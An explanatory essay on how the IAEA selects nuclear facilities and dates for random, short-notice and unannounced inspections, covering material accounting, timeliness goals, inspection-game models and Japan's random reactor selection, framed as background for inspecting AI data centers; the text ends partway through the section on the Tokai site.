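# How the IAEA selects facilities for random and short-notice inspection, and what this suggests for inspecting AI data centers

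## How IAEA inspections work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and verifies that States do not use declared nuclear material or facilities to make weapons. Its verification measures, called safeguards, are inspections, measurements, seals, cameras and bookkeeping. More than 180 countries have a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agency has about 270 inspectors, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards*, and its verification budget was about 148 million euros in 2020. Because inspectors cannot be everywhere, the IAEA has to decide where to send them, how often, and with how much warning. It has been making these decisions since its first field inspection in 1962, and any future inspectorate for large AI data centers would face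 them too.

Nuclear weapons are made mainly from highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and an enrichment plant raises that share. Uranium enriched to below 20% is called low-enriched uranium and is the usual fuel for power reactors. At 20% or above it is called highly enriched uranium, which a weapon maker can use without enriching it further. Plutonium forms inside the fuel as a reactor runs, and it remains in the highly radioactive spent fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it. The IAEA's approach to inspection depends largely on how many of these steps a material still has to go through before it can be used in a bomb.

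### What a State declares

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear-weapon States. Every other party must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and 175 such agreements existed in early 2020. They follow one template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which requires a State to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, whether on its territory or under its control elsewhere. The accounting rules do not cover mines or ore processing.

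The State must run a national system of accounting for nuclear material. It sends the IAEA an initial report on all the nuclear material it holds within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. It also supplies design information for each facility, including the facility's purpose, capacity, location and layout and the path of material through it. For a new facility, this information is due before any nuclear material arrives. The State then reports every change in stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened, and reports a full balance after each physical stocktaking. Operators keep the underlying records for at least five years.

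The unit of all this bookkeeping is the material balance area, which may be a storage vault, a reactor core or a processing hall. Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues (2019), in *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, compare it to a bank account. Take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and the result is the book inventory, the amount that ought to be there. Then measure what is there:

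material unaccounted for = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock

At a reactor, the material sits in countable fuel assemblies, so the amount of material unaccounted for should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. At a plant that handles powder, liquid or gas, the amount is rarely zero because every measurement has some error. The IAEA (2022) expects the material balance to have an uncertainty of 0.2% at uranium enrichment plants, 0.3% at uranium fuel fabrication plants and 1% at plutonium reprocessing plants. For a reprocessing plant with 800 kilograms of plutonium in its balance, 1% is a standard error of 8 kilograms, about the amount the IAEA assumes is needed for one bomb.

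Inspectors compare the plant's records, the State's reports and the material itself. At the plant, they check the accounting records against operating records such as a reactor's power output, which indicates how much plutonium it has made. They also check both sets of records against the State's reports to the IAEA and update the book inventory to the day of the visit. Then they count items, weigh containers, take radiation readings and send samples to a laboratory. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits, so inspectors do not have to measure everything again.

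The comparison has to detect two ways of hiding a removal of material. A State might leave its records unchanged, which an inspector can discover only by measuring an affected container. Or it might record the remaining stock accurately and hope that the loss passes for measurement error. Only statistical analysis of the material balance can detect this second method, and it works poorly where measurements are imprecise or the plant is very large.

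### How much, and how soon

The template sets the objective of "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" but gives no figures for "timely" or "significant quantities". The IAEA set those figures later, drawing on a 1967 United Nations report and advice from nuclear-weapon States. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for processing losses. The timeliness goal is how quickly the IAEA wants to detect that a significant quantity is missing. It roughly corresponds to the conversion time, which is the estimated time a prepared State would need to turn the material into finished metal parts.

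| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unirradiated | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
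| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 12 months |

In reactor fuel enriched to 4%, 75 kilograms of uranium-235 means nearly 1.9 tonnes of uranium.

These are planning figures, and some are open to question. Rosenthal and colleagues cite a US government document according to which 4 kilograms of plutonium, half the official quantity, would hypothetically be enough for one device. They call the conversion times very rough estimates that are applied equally to States with very different technical skill. The one-month goal for fresh plutonium is longer than the conversion time it is supposed to match, so a well-prepared State could finish its metal parts before the detection deadline. The twelve-month goal for low-enriched uranium dates from the era of gaseous diffusion plants, which were huge and could not be switched quickly to weapons-grade output. Rosenthal and colleagues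 think a goal set today, with centrifuges in mind, would be much shorter than a year.

### The yearly check and the visits between

The physical inventory verification is the fixed event in the inspection calendar. Normally once a year, the operator counts and measures all the nuclear material in a balance area and closes the accounts. IAEA inspectors come during or soon after this stocktaking and check the operator's itemized list against the material. At a power reactor, the obvious time to do this is during refueling, when the core is open. Many reactors now run for about 18 months between refuelings, so in a year without one, inspectors verify the fuel outside the core and rely on the seal that has been on the core since the last full check.

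One such check a year is enough for low-enriched uranium, which has a twelve-month timeliness goal. It is not enough for spent fuel, which has a three-month goal, because a State could remove assemblies the day after the check and have most of a year before the next one. The IAEA therefore added interim inspections, which are routine visits between two physical inventory verifications. The choice of timeliness goal determined much of the agency's travel. Rosenthal and colleagues explain that a three-month goal meant four visits a year to each reactor, whereas a one-year goal might have needed only one.

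The law sets a ceiling on all this. The unit is the person-day of inspection, a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for up to eight hours; an hour's visit uses up a whole one. The ceilings in the IAEA template run as follows:

- A reactor or a sealed store: 50 person-days a year.
- Any other plant with plutonium, or with uranium enriched above 5%: 30 × √E person-days a year, and never less than 450.
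- All remaining plants: 100 + 0.4 × E person-days a year.

E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms", a unit that weights material by how useful it is for weapons. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. Uranium enriched to 1% or more counts as its weight times the square of its enrichment, so 400 tonnes at 4% come to 640 effective kilograms. At 640 effective kilograms, the ceiling is 356 person-days for a fuel fabrication plant using this uranium and about 759 for a plutonium plant. Facilities with no more than five effective kilograms get at most one routine inspection a year.

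Actual inspection effort can be far below the limit. For example, four one-day visits by two inspectors use only eight of the fifty person-days allowed for a reactor. Under the template, the IAEA must keep routine inspections to the minimum that is still effective, and a State can ask for consultations if it thinks inspectors are concentrating unduly on particular facilities.

### The Safeguards Criteria

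The IAEA needed a working rule for inspections between the ceiling and the minimum, so from 1988 to 1995 it wrote the Safeguards Criteria. These set out what inspectors had to do at each type of facility, how often and how thoroughly, depending on the kind and amount of material there. The criteria were the same everywhere. They were based on the assumptions that any State might divert material, would try to hide the diversion, and could carry out every later step toward a weapon, even if nobody had seen any sign of the plants required. Using the same criteria everywhere protected the IAEA from accusations of discriminating between States, and made inspectors easier to train and their results easier to compare.

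The IAEA measures the thoroughness of a check by its detection probability, the chance that a given inspection plan would find a specified violation. The levels are usually 20% (low), 50% (medium) and 90% (high), with higher levels for more sensitive material. These levels can't be derived from physics, and the IAEA can hardly know how large a risk of detection would deter a government, so it chose values for the one variable it controls.

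What the levels cost is easier to work out. To choose how many items to measure, inspectors use the formula

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, β the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and D the number of items a State would have to empty to get a significant quantity. Suppose that a vault holds 100 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium each. A State needs four cans. Inspectors who want a 20% chance of picking at least one of the four must measure 6 cans, for 50% they must measure 16, and for 90% they need 44. These percentages hold only if the instrument recognizes an emptied can when it meets one; with partly emptied cans and imperfect instruments, the true detection probability is lower.

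Because the inspection plan was uniform and negotiated, the inspected State knew much of it in advance, including the timing of many visits, a weakness that Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge. The template partly addresses this by allowing the IAEA to make some of its routine inspections without notice. Rosenthal and colleagues also report that nobody has detected a meaningful diversion of declared material from a safeguarded facility. That record is equally consistent with successful deterrence and with States that wanted a bomb looking for their material elsewhere.

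### Iraq and the turn to integrated safeguards

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA powers in Iraq far beyond those in an ordinary agreement, including short-notice access to suspect sites. Inspectors uncovered an extensive weapons program that Iraq had never declared. The IAEA's Board of Governors, its body of member governments, also found that Iraq had misused declared material and facilities, so ordinary inspections had missed violations at declared sites too. In 1992, inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's first declaration and concluded that it was hiding plutonium. Until then, the IAEA had spent almost all its effort checking declared stocks, but even perfect inspections of a declared reactor reveal little about an undeclared plant.

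The IAEA began reforming its safeguards in 1993. It already had the legal authority for some of the new measures, such as environmental sampling (wiping surfaces to collect traces of nuclear material), satellite images and more unannounced inspections. Other measures needed new authority, so in 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which each State may choose to bring into force. A State that does so also declares fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, every building on a nuclear site, the manufacture of certain equipment, uranium mines, and exports of specified nuclear-related goods. It also grants "complementary access", which lets the IAEA make visits beyond ordinary inspections to follow up a question or an inconsistency.

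When both agreements are in force in a State, the IAEA can seek to draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material there, declared or not, remained in peaceful activities. To do so, it must find no sign of diversion, of undeclared production at declared sites, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The IAEA first drew this conclusion for a State in 1999, and by 2019 it was doing so for 69. States with the broader conclusion can move to integrated safeguards, an optimized mix of measures under the two agreements that usually involves fewer routine inspections. The IAEA first applied integrated safeguards in 2001 and had extended them to 67 States by 2018.

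The argument for inspecting some material less often is that it needs further processing before it can be used in a weapon. Spent fuel must be reprocessed, and low-enriched uranium must be enriched further. The old Criteria assumed that any country might have plants to do this. The U.S. Department of Energy argues that once the IAEA has good grounds to believe that a State has no hidden reprocessing plant, it can visit spent-fuel stores less often and use the time elsewhere. A State that took the fuel would first have to build a reprocessing plant, and wider access gives inspectors a chance to notice it. The IAEA therefore relaxed the timeliness goals for material that needs further processing. The argument does not apply to separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which need neither reprocessing nor further enrichment.

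In the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the Director General wrote that absolute assurance is impossible and that checking nuclear accounts in the field would remain at the core of safeguards work. The IAEA therefore kept a yearly inventory check but made fewer interim visits. On a fixed schedule, this would have left gaps of many months that a State could predict. When inspection dates are unpredictable, an operator has to be ready all the time.

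## Random dates, short notice and no notice

Integrated safeguards made interim visits rarer, so the timing of each one matters more. The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines random, short notice and unannounced inspections separately, though people often use "random" and "unannounced" interchangeably. A random inspection takes place on a randomly chosen date. A short notice inspection comes with less notice than the standard rule requires. In an unannounced inspection, the State gets no notice before the inspectors arrive.

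An inspection can be unannounced without being random, or random without being at short notice. If inspectors arrive unannounced in the first week of March every year, the operator can predict the visit. If they pick a random date but announce it a week ahead, the operator has a week to prepare. The short notice random inspection, which the IAEA developed for fuel fabrication plants, combines a random date with short notice. The IAEA glossary describes "limited frequency unannounced access", used at enrichment plants, as access at short notice, despite the word "unannounced".

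### What the law allows

Paragraph 83 of the IAEA's 1972 template for safeguards agreements sets the minimum notice for inspections. For a routine inspection, it is 24 hours at facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and one week elsewhere. The notice must name the inspectors, the facilities they will visit and the period of the visit, so the State knows which facilities to get ready. If the inspectors are coming from abroad, the notice must also give the place and time of their arrival in the country.

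Paragraph 84 makes an exception by allowing the IAEA, as a supplementary measure, to carry out a portion of its routine inspections without advance notice, "in accordance with the principle of random sampling". The paragraph does not specify how large the portion may be, but these visits count toward the same yearly allowance of person-days as other routine inspections. Random sampling also means that the IAEA needs no suspicion to justify a visit and a State need not take one as an accusation.

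Two requirements in the same paragraph make inspections less of a surprise. The IAEA must take account of the operating program that the State has supplied. Whenever practicable, it must also tell the State from time to time about its general program of announced and unannounced inspections, including the general periods in which it expects to make them. How much surprise this removes depends on the length of the periods, which could be as uninformative as "between January and December" or as close to a fixed date as "the second half of March".

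### What each property prevents

A State can hide a violation by planning around the inspection calendar, or by cleaning up once it knows that inspectors are coming. Under a fixed quarterly schedule, it can remove fuel the day after a visit and borrow identical items from another plant just before the next one. Random dates make this harder to plan because the State doesn't know when the next inspection will be. But if the notice is long enough to bring in the borrowed items, the State can wait until it is notified and borrow them then.

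Short notice rules out any clean-up that takes longer than the notice period. Trucking fuel assemblies between plants may take days, but closing a valve or wheeling a container into another room takes minutes. Short notice also does little if the inspection date is predictable, because the State can start cleaning up before it receives notice.

When inspectors give no notice, the State can respond only in the time they take to get from the gate to the evidence. Even so, the traces of some violations disappear before inspectors arrive. The IAEA accounts for this by splitting the detection probability into two parts. The selection probability is the chance that inspectors make the right check while the evidence still exists, which depends on how often they check and how long the evidence lasts. The identification probability is the chance that they then recognize the violation from that check.

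Suppose misuse of a plant leaves evidence that lasts 30 days, and inspectors visit on four independent random days a year. The chance that at least one visit falls within those 30 days is 1 − (1 − 30/365)⁴, or 29%. If the evidence lasts three days, the chance is 3%. Removing the notice cannot raise that 3%. To raise it, the inspectorate would need more visits or something that makes the evidence last longer, such as a seal that stays broken or a camera that keeps its recordings.

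The usefulness of a random date announced a week ahead depends on whether the operator can hide misuse within that week. At a store of sealed spent-fuel casks, a State that has opened a cask can do little with the week unless it can forge the seal, so the random date keeps nearly all its value. At a plant where the operator can remove every trace of misuse in a week, the random date is almost useless, because the operator can continue the misuse until the notice arrives.

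Cameras can take the place of surprise. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010) describes an IAEA proposal for random visits to German spent-fuel stores with 24 hours' notice. Cameras record the stores between the notice and the visit, and the inspector reviews the recordings on arrival for undeclared activity. The 24 hours also give inspectors from EURATOM, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, time to join.

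An unannounced inspection involves no legal notice, but the State has effective notice once it can guess that inspectors are coming. If an inspector needs a new visa for every trip, the State can tell roughly when the visit will happen, and officials already know the inspectors' names because each State has to accept its inspectors individually. The Model Additional Protocol reduces this problem by requiring multiple-entry visas that last at least a year. Escort arrangements can also reveal a visit in advance. A State may have its officials accompany inspectors as long as this does not delay them, but if the escort has to travel from the capital, either the inspectors wait at the gate or somebody has to call ahead.

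How much a leak matters depends on what it reveals. Inspectors' arrival at the airport reveals little about which plant they will visit if the country has dozens of facilities and inspectors come and go all year, but nearly everything if it has only one facility. It is useful to compare the time between the first sign of a visit and the inspectors' entry into the relevant room with the time a clean-up would take.

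### Choosing the date of a single visit

Even if an inspection comes with no warning, the inspectorate has to choose its date. Suppose the year ends with a full check that finds any violation, and the inspectorate can make one interim visit, which finds any violation already under way. The State wants the delay between starting a violation and its discovery to be as long as possible, and the inspectorate wants it to be as short as possible. The models treat the State and the plant operator as one player.

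A fixed visit at midyear lets a violation continue for up to half a year. The State can start one on January 1 and continue it until the visit, or start just after the visit and continue until the full check. Any other fixed date makes one of these periods longer.

Drawing the date uniformly from the whole year does no better against the worst case. The average visit still falls at midyear, so a State that starts on January 1 can still expect half a year. The inspectorate has to weight the draw, using the density

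p(x) = 1/(1 − x) for x between 0 and 1 − 1/e

where x is the date as a fraction of the year and e is about 2.718. The visit then falls somewhere between January 1 and about August 19, with later dates in that range more likely than earlier ones. To draw a date, the inspectorate picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and sets x = 1 − e^(−u).

Suppose that the State starts at time s, before the last possible visit. If the visit has already taken place, the violation lasts until the end of the year, a delay of 1 − s. If the visit is still to come, the delay is x − s. Weighting each case by the density gives

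- visit already over: −(1 − s) ln(1 − s)
- visit still to come: (1 − s) ln(1 − s) + 1/e

The logarithms cancel, so the expected delay is 1/e of a year (about 0.37 years, or 4.4 months) for any starting date up to August 19. A State that starts later will face no interim visit, but the full check is then less than 4.4 months away.

Diamond (1982), in *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*, solved the problem for any fixed number of visits. With one visit, no schedule can beat 1/e, because the State can guarantee itself at least that much by starting on January 1 with probability 1/e and otherwise at a random date up to August 19.

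Inspectorates can rarely choose from every day of the year. Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, calculated the expected delay when only certain dates are possible. With three quarterly dates, the best plan picks them with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the expected delay is 0.46 of a year. With twelve evenly spaced dates it falls to 0.39, and with a hundred to 0.371. Roughly one possible date a month gives most of the benefit, so an inspectorate can keep a workable travel schedule with little added delay.

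### When the State can wait

All of this assumes that the State fixes its starting date in advance and keeps to it whatever it sees. That might be true if the violation needs long preparation that the State cannot pause. But a State that is ready to act can wait until the inspectors leave. If it knows that they come only once a year, it is then safe from inspection until the full check.

Choosing the date of the visit at random cannot guarantee an expected delay of less than half a year. Let m be the average date of the visit, as a fraction of the year. A State that starts on January 1 can expect a delay of m, and one that waits for the visit and then starts can expect 1 − m. These add up to a full year, so at least one of them is half a year or more. A fixed visit at midyear limits the delay to half a year, which is as good as any random draw can do.

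Avenhaus and Krieger reached the same result and based an unexpected recommendation on it. If the authorities cannot agree on which model to use, they should plan for a State that can wait, and they may then announce the date of the visit. But in the models, warning the operator does not change a visit's chance of finding a violation, and Avenhaus and Krieger deliberately left out what an operator could camouflage during the notice period. Their result therefore does not justify announcing visits at a plant where an operator could clean up within a week.

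Their formulas also cover two visits, and visits that sometimes miss a violation. The table gives the expected delay in years under the best schedule for each case.

| Interim visits a year | Chance that a visit finds the violation | State commits in advance | State can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

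The average delay before detection falls below the three-month goal for spent fuel only with two perfect visits against a State that commits in advance. Against a State that can wait, two visits that each catch half of all violations give the same average delay as one perfect visit. Avenhaus and Krieger give an example with 100 sealed casks, one of which the State has opened. Checking 78 seals in one visit or 39 in each of two visits gives the same expected delay, a little under seven months. The single thorough visit is then usually the better choice because each trip adds to the cost.

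The delays also affect deterrence. In the model, a State gains with every month that its violation goes undiscovered and incurs a penalty on discovery, so it complies if the penalty exceeds the gain over the expected delay. A penalty equal to five months of gain would deter a State that commits in advance if the inspectorate uses the weighted draw, which has an expected delay of 4.4 months, but not if it always visits at midyear. The same penalty would not deter a State that can wait for a single visit before acting. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, nobody has put numbers on these gains and penalties, so an inspectorate cannot yet use the model to work out how many visits are enough.

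### Keeping another visit possible

Inspectors can remove the safe period after a visit by making sure the State never knows that a visit is the last. For example, they could hold a lottery every morning with a 1-in-365 chance of an inspection that day, regardless of when they last visited. They would still average one visit a year. A State that starts a violation just after a visit and needs three months to finish would run a 22% risk that inspectors return in that time. With a single guaranteed visit, it would run no risk until the full check.

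With the lottery, no inspector comes before the full check in about 37% of years, and a State that starts on January 1 can expect a delay of 0.63 of a year, compared with half a year under a fixed midyear visit. An inspectorate could bring the expected delay back to half a year by doubling the daily odds and stopping the lottery at midyear, but the State would then know that no random visit will come from July to December. It seems better to guarantee one visit and add a modest chance of a second, which requires some extra visits but leaves the State unsure that it is safe.

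An inspectorate with many facilities can get a similar effect by spreading a fixed number of visits over them at random. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that an operator normally learns the yearly number of visits to its plant after the first year, but can't do so if that number is set by a random draw across a larger group of facilities.

Another reason to keep visits possible late in the year is that the IAEA's timeliness goals are deadlines, and an average detection time can hide a failure to meet them. Under the weighted draw, a State that starts a violation on January 1 has only a 29% chance of being found within three months. One that starts on August 20 and needs three months will finish by November 20, before any inspector comes, even though its expected delay looks satisfactory. Lu's *A Model for Randomized Unannounced Inspections at Any Time* instead designs random visits to meet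 the timeliness and detection goals directly, without relying on an average detection time. Avenhaus and Krieger also considered a deadline model but preferred the average, partly because governments react so slowly to a discovered violation that missing a deadline by a few days may change little. That is a fair point, but an inspectorate that has promised detection within three months still has to check whether its schedule meets that deadline.

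### False alarms

Inspectors sometimes raise a false alarm, reporting a problem where none exists, and clearing it up takes both sides time and effort. In a second work, *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) examined whether false alarms should change the dates of two yearly visits when the State can wait. They found that false alarms move the best dates a little earlier, by an amount that depends on the false alarm rate and how much trouble an alarm causes the operator. They concluded that planners can ignore the effect.

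In their numerical example, visits miss half of all violations. Without false alarms, the best dates are one quarter and one half of the way through the year. With false alarms, they move to 0.16 and 0.37 of the way through, a month or more earlier. But a shift this large requires a false alarm rate of at least 10% under the model's assumptions about costs, and the IAEA generally sets its rate at around 1%. At 1%, the same formulas move the visits by less than five days. False alarms therefore barely change the best dates when measurements are careful, but this would not hold for a new inspectorate whose instruments raise false alarms often.

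*Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) also compares fixing both inspection dates in January with waiting until after the first visit to choose the second date. The best dates and the expected results are the same either way, even though an inspectorate that waits may learn from a cleared-up false alarm that no violation was under way at the time of the first visit. The inspectorate can therefore plan a whole year's travel at once without losing anything, provided that it keeps the plan secret where secrecy matters.

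## Random interim inspections at reactors and nuclear sites

Choosing inspection dates at random hides when inspectors will come, but they still have to visit every reactor. To make fewer interim visits than there are reactors, the inspectorate must also choose which reactors to visit, and it can do so at random. Inspectors already used random sampling inside facilities, where they measured a few of the containers in a vault and accepted the rest if they found nothing wrong. The next step was to sample whole reactors in the same way.

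### The proposal of 1984

In *L'application de garanties au cycle du combustible* (1984), Gruemm, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, discussed a proposal for States with many power reactors of the same type. Inspectors would arrive unexpectedly at a few randomly chosen reactors and skip the rest. Supporters argued that the deterrent effect of surprise would make up for the missing checks. Gruemm thought the idea needed careful study and had several doubts about it.

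One practical doubt was that visas and escorts would alert operators to many visits in advance. Operators also have to bring their records up to date for an inspection to be effective, and inspectors can check a reactor core only when the lid is off. The savings also looked small. Seven States had more than five power reactors of one type under safeguards, and these reactors accounted for about 19% of planned inspection effort. Halving that effort would save 9.5% of planned effort. But the IAEA had only enough staff for about half of its planned inspections, so Gruemm estimated the real saving at about 5%.

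The political obstacle to a lottery among similar reactors was equal treatment. A lottery saves effort only in a State with many such reactors, so it would break with the IAEA's uniform approach. If inspectors visited a quarter of the reactors in a State with twenty, a State with one reactor could fairly ask why that reactor still had to receive every visit. Gruemm wanted an objective reason, acceptable to member States, for any such difference, and proof that the new method would be at least as effective as the old one. There was also a legal difficulty, because the IAEA has to draw a conclusion for each material balance area, and Gruemm asked how it could do this for reactors it had skipped.

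The IAEA held two consultants' meetings on the question, according to Sanborn and Lu's *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*. At the first, in 1984, the consultants supported further tests of random selection. At the second, in 1991, the consultants accepted the technical basis but noted problems with keeping the plans confidential and with inspectors' morale. They also returned to Gruemm's question of what to report about a facility that had not been selected.

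The limits of surveillance cameras were another reason to wait. Hakkila, Markin and Mullen (1991) wrote in *Future Issues in International Safeguards* that surveillance equipment could run unattended for at most three months. If inspectors skipped a reactor, the IAEA would lose the camera record as well as the visit. Hakkila and colleagues proposed larger storage and cameras that keep only scenes with movement. In December 2001, the IAEA carried out its first fully remote inspection, at the Mühleberg reactor in Switzerland.

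The political obstacle also became smaller. Gruemm had considered saving more by assuming that States under full safeguards have no secret enrichment or reprocessing plants, but thought member States were unlikely to agree. The broader conclusion later allowed the IAEA to reach a similar position for each State individually, based on evidence. This gave it an objective reason to treat similar reactors in two States differently.

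### Japan's light water reactors

Japan was the first State with a large nuclear industry to move to integrated safeguards. The IAEA reported the broader conclusion for Japan in June 2004 and then changed its inspections in stages, by type of facility. According to *我が国の取組み* ("Our Country's Efforts"), a chapter by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), the new approach began in September 2004 at spent-fuel stores, most research reactors, and power reactors without mixed oxide (MOX) fuel, which contains plutonium as well as uranium. In January 2005, the IAEA extended it to the remaining power reactors and to the plants that make low-enriched uranium fuel.

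Nearly all of these power reactors are light water reactors, the most common type in the world. According to ATOMICA (2006), a Japanese online encyclopedia of nuclear energy, those with low-enriched uranium fuel each have a 20% chance of being selected for an interim inspection. A selected reactor receives one such inspection that year, on a randomly chosen day. MOX-fuelled reactors are excluded from the random selection and have an interim inspection every three months.

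Every reactor still has a scheduled physical inventory verification when the operator shuts it down for periodic maintenance, so a reactor that is not drawn misses only an interim inspection. This largely answers Gruemm's legal question, because the IAEA still verifies each reactor's inventory directly.

The IAEA presumably chooses the reactor and the day, as it does at the Tokai site described below. The 20% rate dates from 2006, and the current rate does not appear to be public. The IAEA has since introduced a State-level approach for Japan, an internal plan that it approved in 2016 and had extended to all facility types by April 2023.

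Setting an inspection rate for each reactor is fairer than setting a fixed number of visits for each State. At a 20% rate, a State's only reactor has the same chance of inspection as any reactor in a State with fifty. The IAEA developed a standard approach for light water reactors under integrated safeguards, so treatment differs mainly between States that have the broader conclusion and States that do not.

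A 20% probability could mean that the IAEA draws exactly one-fifth of the reactors, or that it holds a separate lottery for each. With 20 reactors, the first method always produces four visits, while the second produces four on average but none in about 1% of years. Either way, all reactors have to go back into the draw every year, so that no operator can count on a few years without another visit after being inspected. The drawback is that about a third of reactors will have no interim visit in a five-year period.

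JAEA reports that inspections fell from an average of at least four per reactor a year to 2.4. ATOMICA also gives about 2.4 but puts the earlier figure at six. The reduction was at least 40%, and 60% if ATOMICA's earlier figure is right.

Most of this reduction came from the IAEA relaxing its timeliness goal for spent fuel from three months to a year, which removed the need for quarterly visits. The lottery then reduced the number of remaining interim visits, since a guaranteed visit to every reactor would add 1.0 to the yearly average and a 20% chance of one adds only 0.2. Most of the 2.4 visits must therefore have some other purpose, and probably include several trips around each maintenance shutdown.

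Japan has its own safeguards inspectors, who work alongside the IAEA's. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, the national regulator, reports that they spent 222 person-days at power reactors in 2023, 167 in 2024 and 183 in 2025. That comes to 3.1 person-days for each of the 54 facilities they inspected in 2024, and 3.3 for each of 55 in 2025. These figures count days of work by national inspectors, so they can't be used to confirm or refute an average of 2.4 IAEA visits. Power reactors accounted for only 9% of all national inspection days in 2025, compared with 37% for three reprocessing facilities.

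The power reactor category, which also includes dry stores for spent fuel at reactor sites, had 58 facilities in 2025, so three had no national inspection. They may be the three damaged units at Fukushima Daiichi. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's report on safeguards in 2025, *我が国における令和7年（2025年）の保障措置活動の実施結果* (2026), normal safeguards work is difficult there, and cameras and radiation monitors provide constant surveillance instead.

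### What a sample of reactors can show

Suppose a State has 20 similar reactors and the inspectorate draws five of them for an interim visit, without picking any reactor twice. If the State is violating its agreement at one reactor, the chance that inspectors visit that reactor is 5/20, or 25%. For a larger number of violating reactors, it is easiest to work out the chance that the draw misses them all:

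P(at least one visit to a violating reactor) = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

N is the number of reactors, n the number drawn, k the number with a violation, and C(N, n) the number of ways to choose n reactors from N. If five reactors are drawn from 20 and four of the 20 have a violation, there are C(20, 5) = 15,504 possible draws, and C(16, 5) = 4,368 of them miss all four. The chance of missing all four is therefore 28%, and the chance of visiting at least one is 72%.

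The last column of the table assumes that each visit to a violating reactor has a 50% chance of finding the violation.

| Reactors with a violation | Inspectors visit at least one | Inspectors find at least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 45% | 24% |
| 3 | 60% | 34% |
| 4 | 72% | 43% |

The rule against repetition slightly raises the chance of selecting a violator. If the same reactor could be drawn more than once, five draws would have a 23% chance of selecting the violator if there were one, and a 67% chance of selecting at least one if there were four. The rule applies only within a year, for the reason given above.

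These figures give the State a reason to keep any violation to a single reactor, where it could probably obtain enough material for a bomb. Japan's power reactors hold about 17,600 tonnes of enriched uranium and 173 tonnes of plutonium, so roughly 1% of the fuel is plutonium. At that concentration, less than a tonne of fuel contains 8 kilograms of plutonium, which is a significant quantity. For a State that wants a single bomb, the 25% in the first row is therefore more relevant, and 72% is too optimistic. The lottery makes it risky to violate at many reactors at once, but the IAEA relies more on the yearly inventory check, seals and cameras to find a violation at one reactor.

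Hakkila and colleagues reasoned that if inspectors find nothing wrong at a random sample of facilities, they can extend that conclusion to the whole group, as they do with containers. This is valid only if every item has an equal chance of selection, and if the operator commits to its inventory list before it learns of the inspection and has too little time afterwards to repair anything it has falsified. Even then, the conclusion can be wrong, because if one of the 20 reactors has a violation, a random selection of five will miss it 75% of the time.

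The reasoning works best when the reactors are alike. The State then gains nothing by choosing one reactor over another, and a violation is equally likely to be detected at any of them. Inspectors can also use the same checks at every reactor, with about the same chance of success.

If the facilities in a group differ, the State can choose to commit a violation at the one where it is most useful or easiest to hide. Suppose the group consists of 19 reactors and a plutonium fuel plant, and inspectors again draw five. They would skip the plant in three years out of four, although a State could turn the plant's material into bomb parts within weeks. Finding no violations at five reactors would provide almost no evidence about the plant. The inspectorate therefore has to sort facilities into groups of similar ones first, or give the more sensitive ones a higher chance of selection. Japan's scheme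 sorts them by excluding MOX-fuelled reactors from the random draw.

Travel can undermine even a well-designed random selection, because inspectors usually visit neighboring reactors on one trip. If they select a region at random and visit every reactor in it, operators elsewhere can work out that they won't be inspected for now. Selecting a few reactors at random in every region avoids this, but inspectors then travel long distances to do little work. Hakkila and colleagues described both options and found disadvantages in each.

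### The Tokai site

The most ambitious Japanese scheme began in August 2008 at the nuclear fuel laboratories in Tokai, which the IAEA calls the JNC-1 site. The site included a reprocessing plant, a plant that converted the recovered plutonium into powder, and the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility, which made MOX fuel for two experimental fast reactors. Much of the material there was separated plutonium, so the IAEA kept the one-month timeliness goal and could not simply make fewer visits, the approach it had taken at ordinary reactors.

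Under the old system, inspectors made 11 interim visits a year to the fuel plant and did the full inventory check in the twelfth month. According to *Integrated Safeguards for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility (PFPF)*, by Nagatani, Asano and colleagues, the operator knew the date of each interim visit well in advance, stopped production for two days and put almost all the plutonium into storage, where inspectors could count and measure it. JAEA, which ran the plant, proposed a replacement in 2004, and Japan and the IAEA agreed on a version for the whole site in March 2007. *Integrated Safeguards (IS) for MOX Fuel Facilities*, by Asano, Takahashi and colleagues, compares the two systems.

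| At the plutonium fuel plant | Scheduled visits | Planned random visits |
|---|---|---|
| Interim visits a year | 11 | Fewer than 10 |
| Effort per visit | 14 person-days over 2 days | 2 person-days in 1 day |
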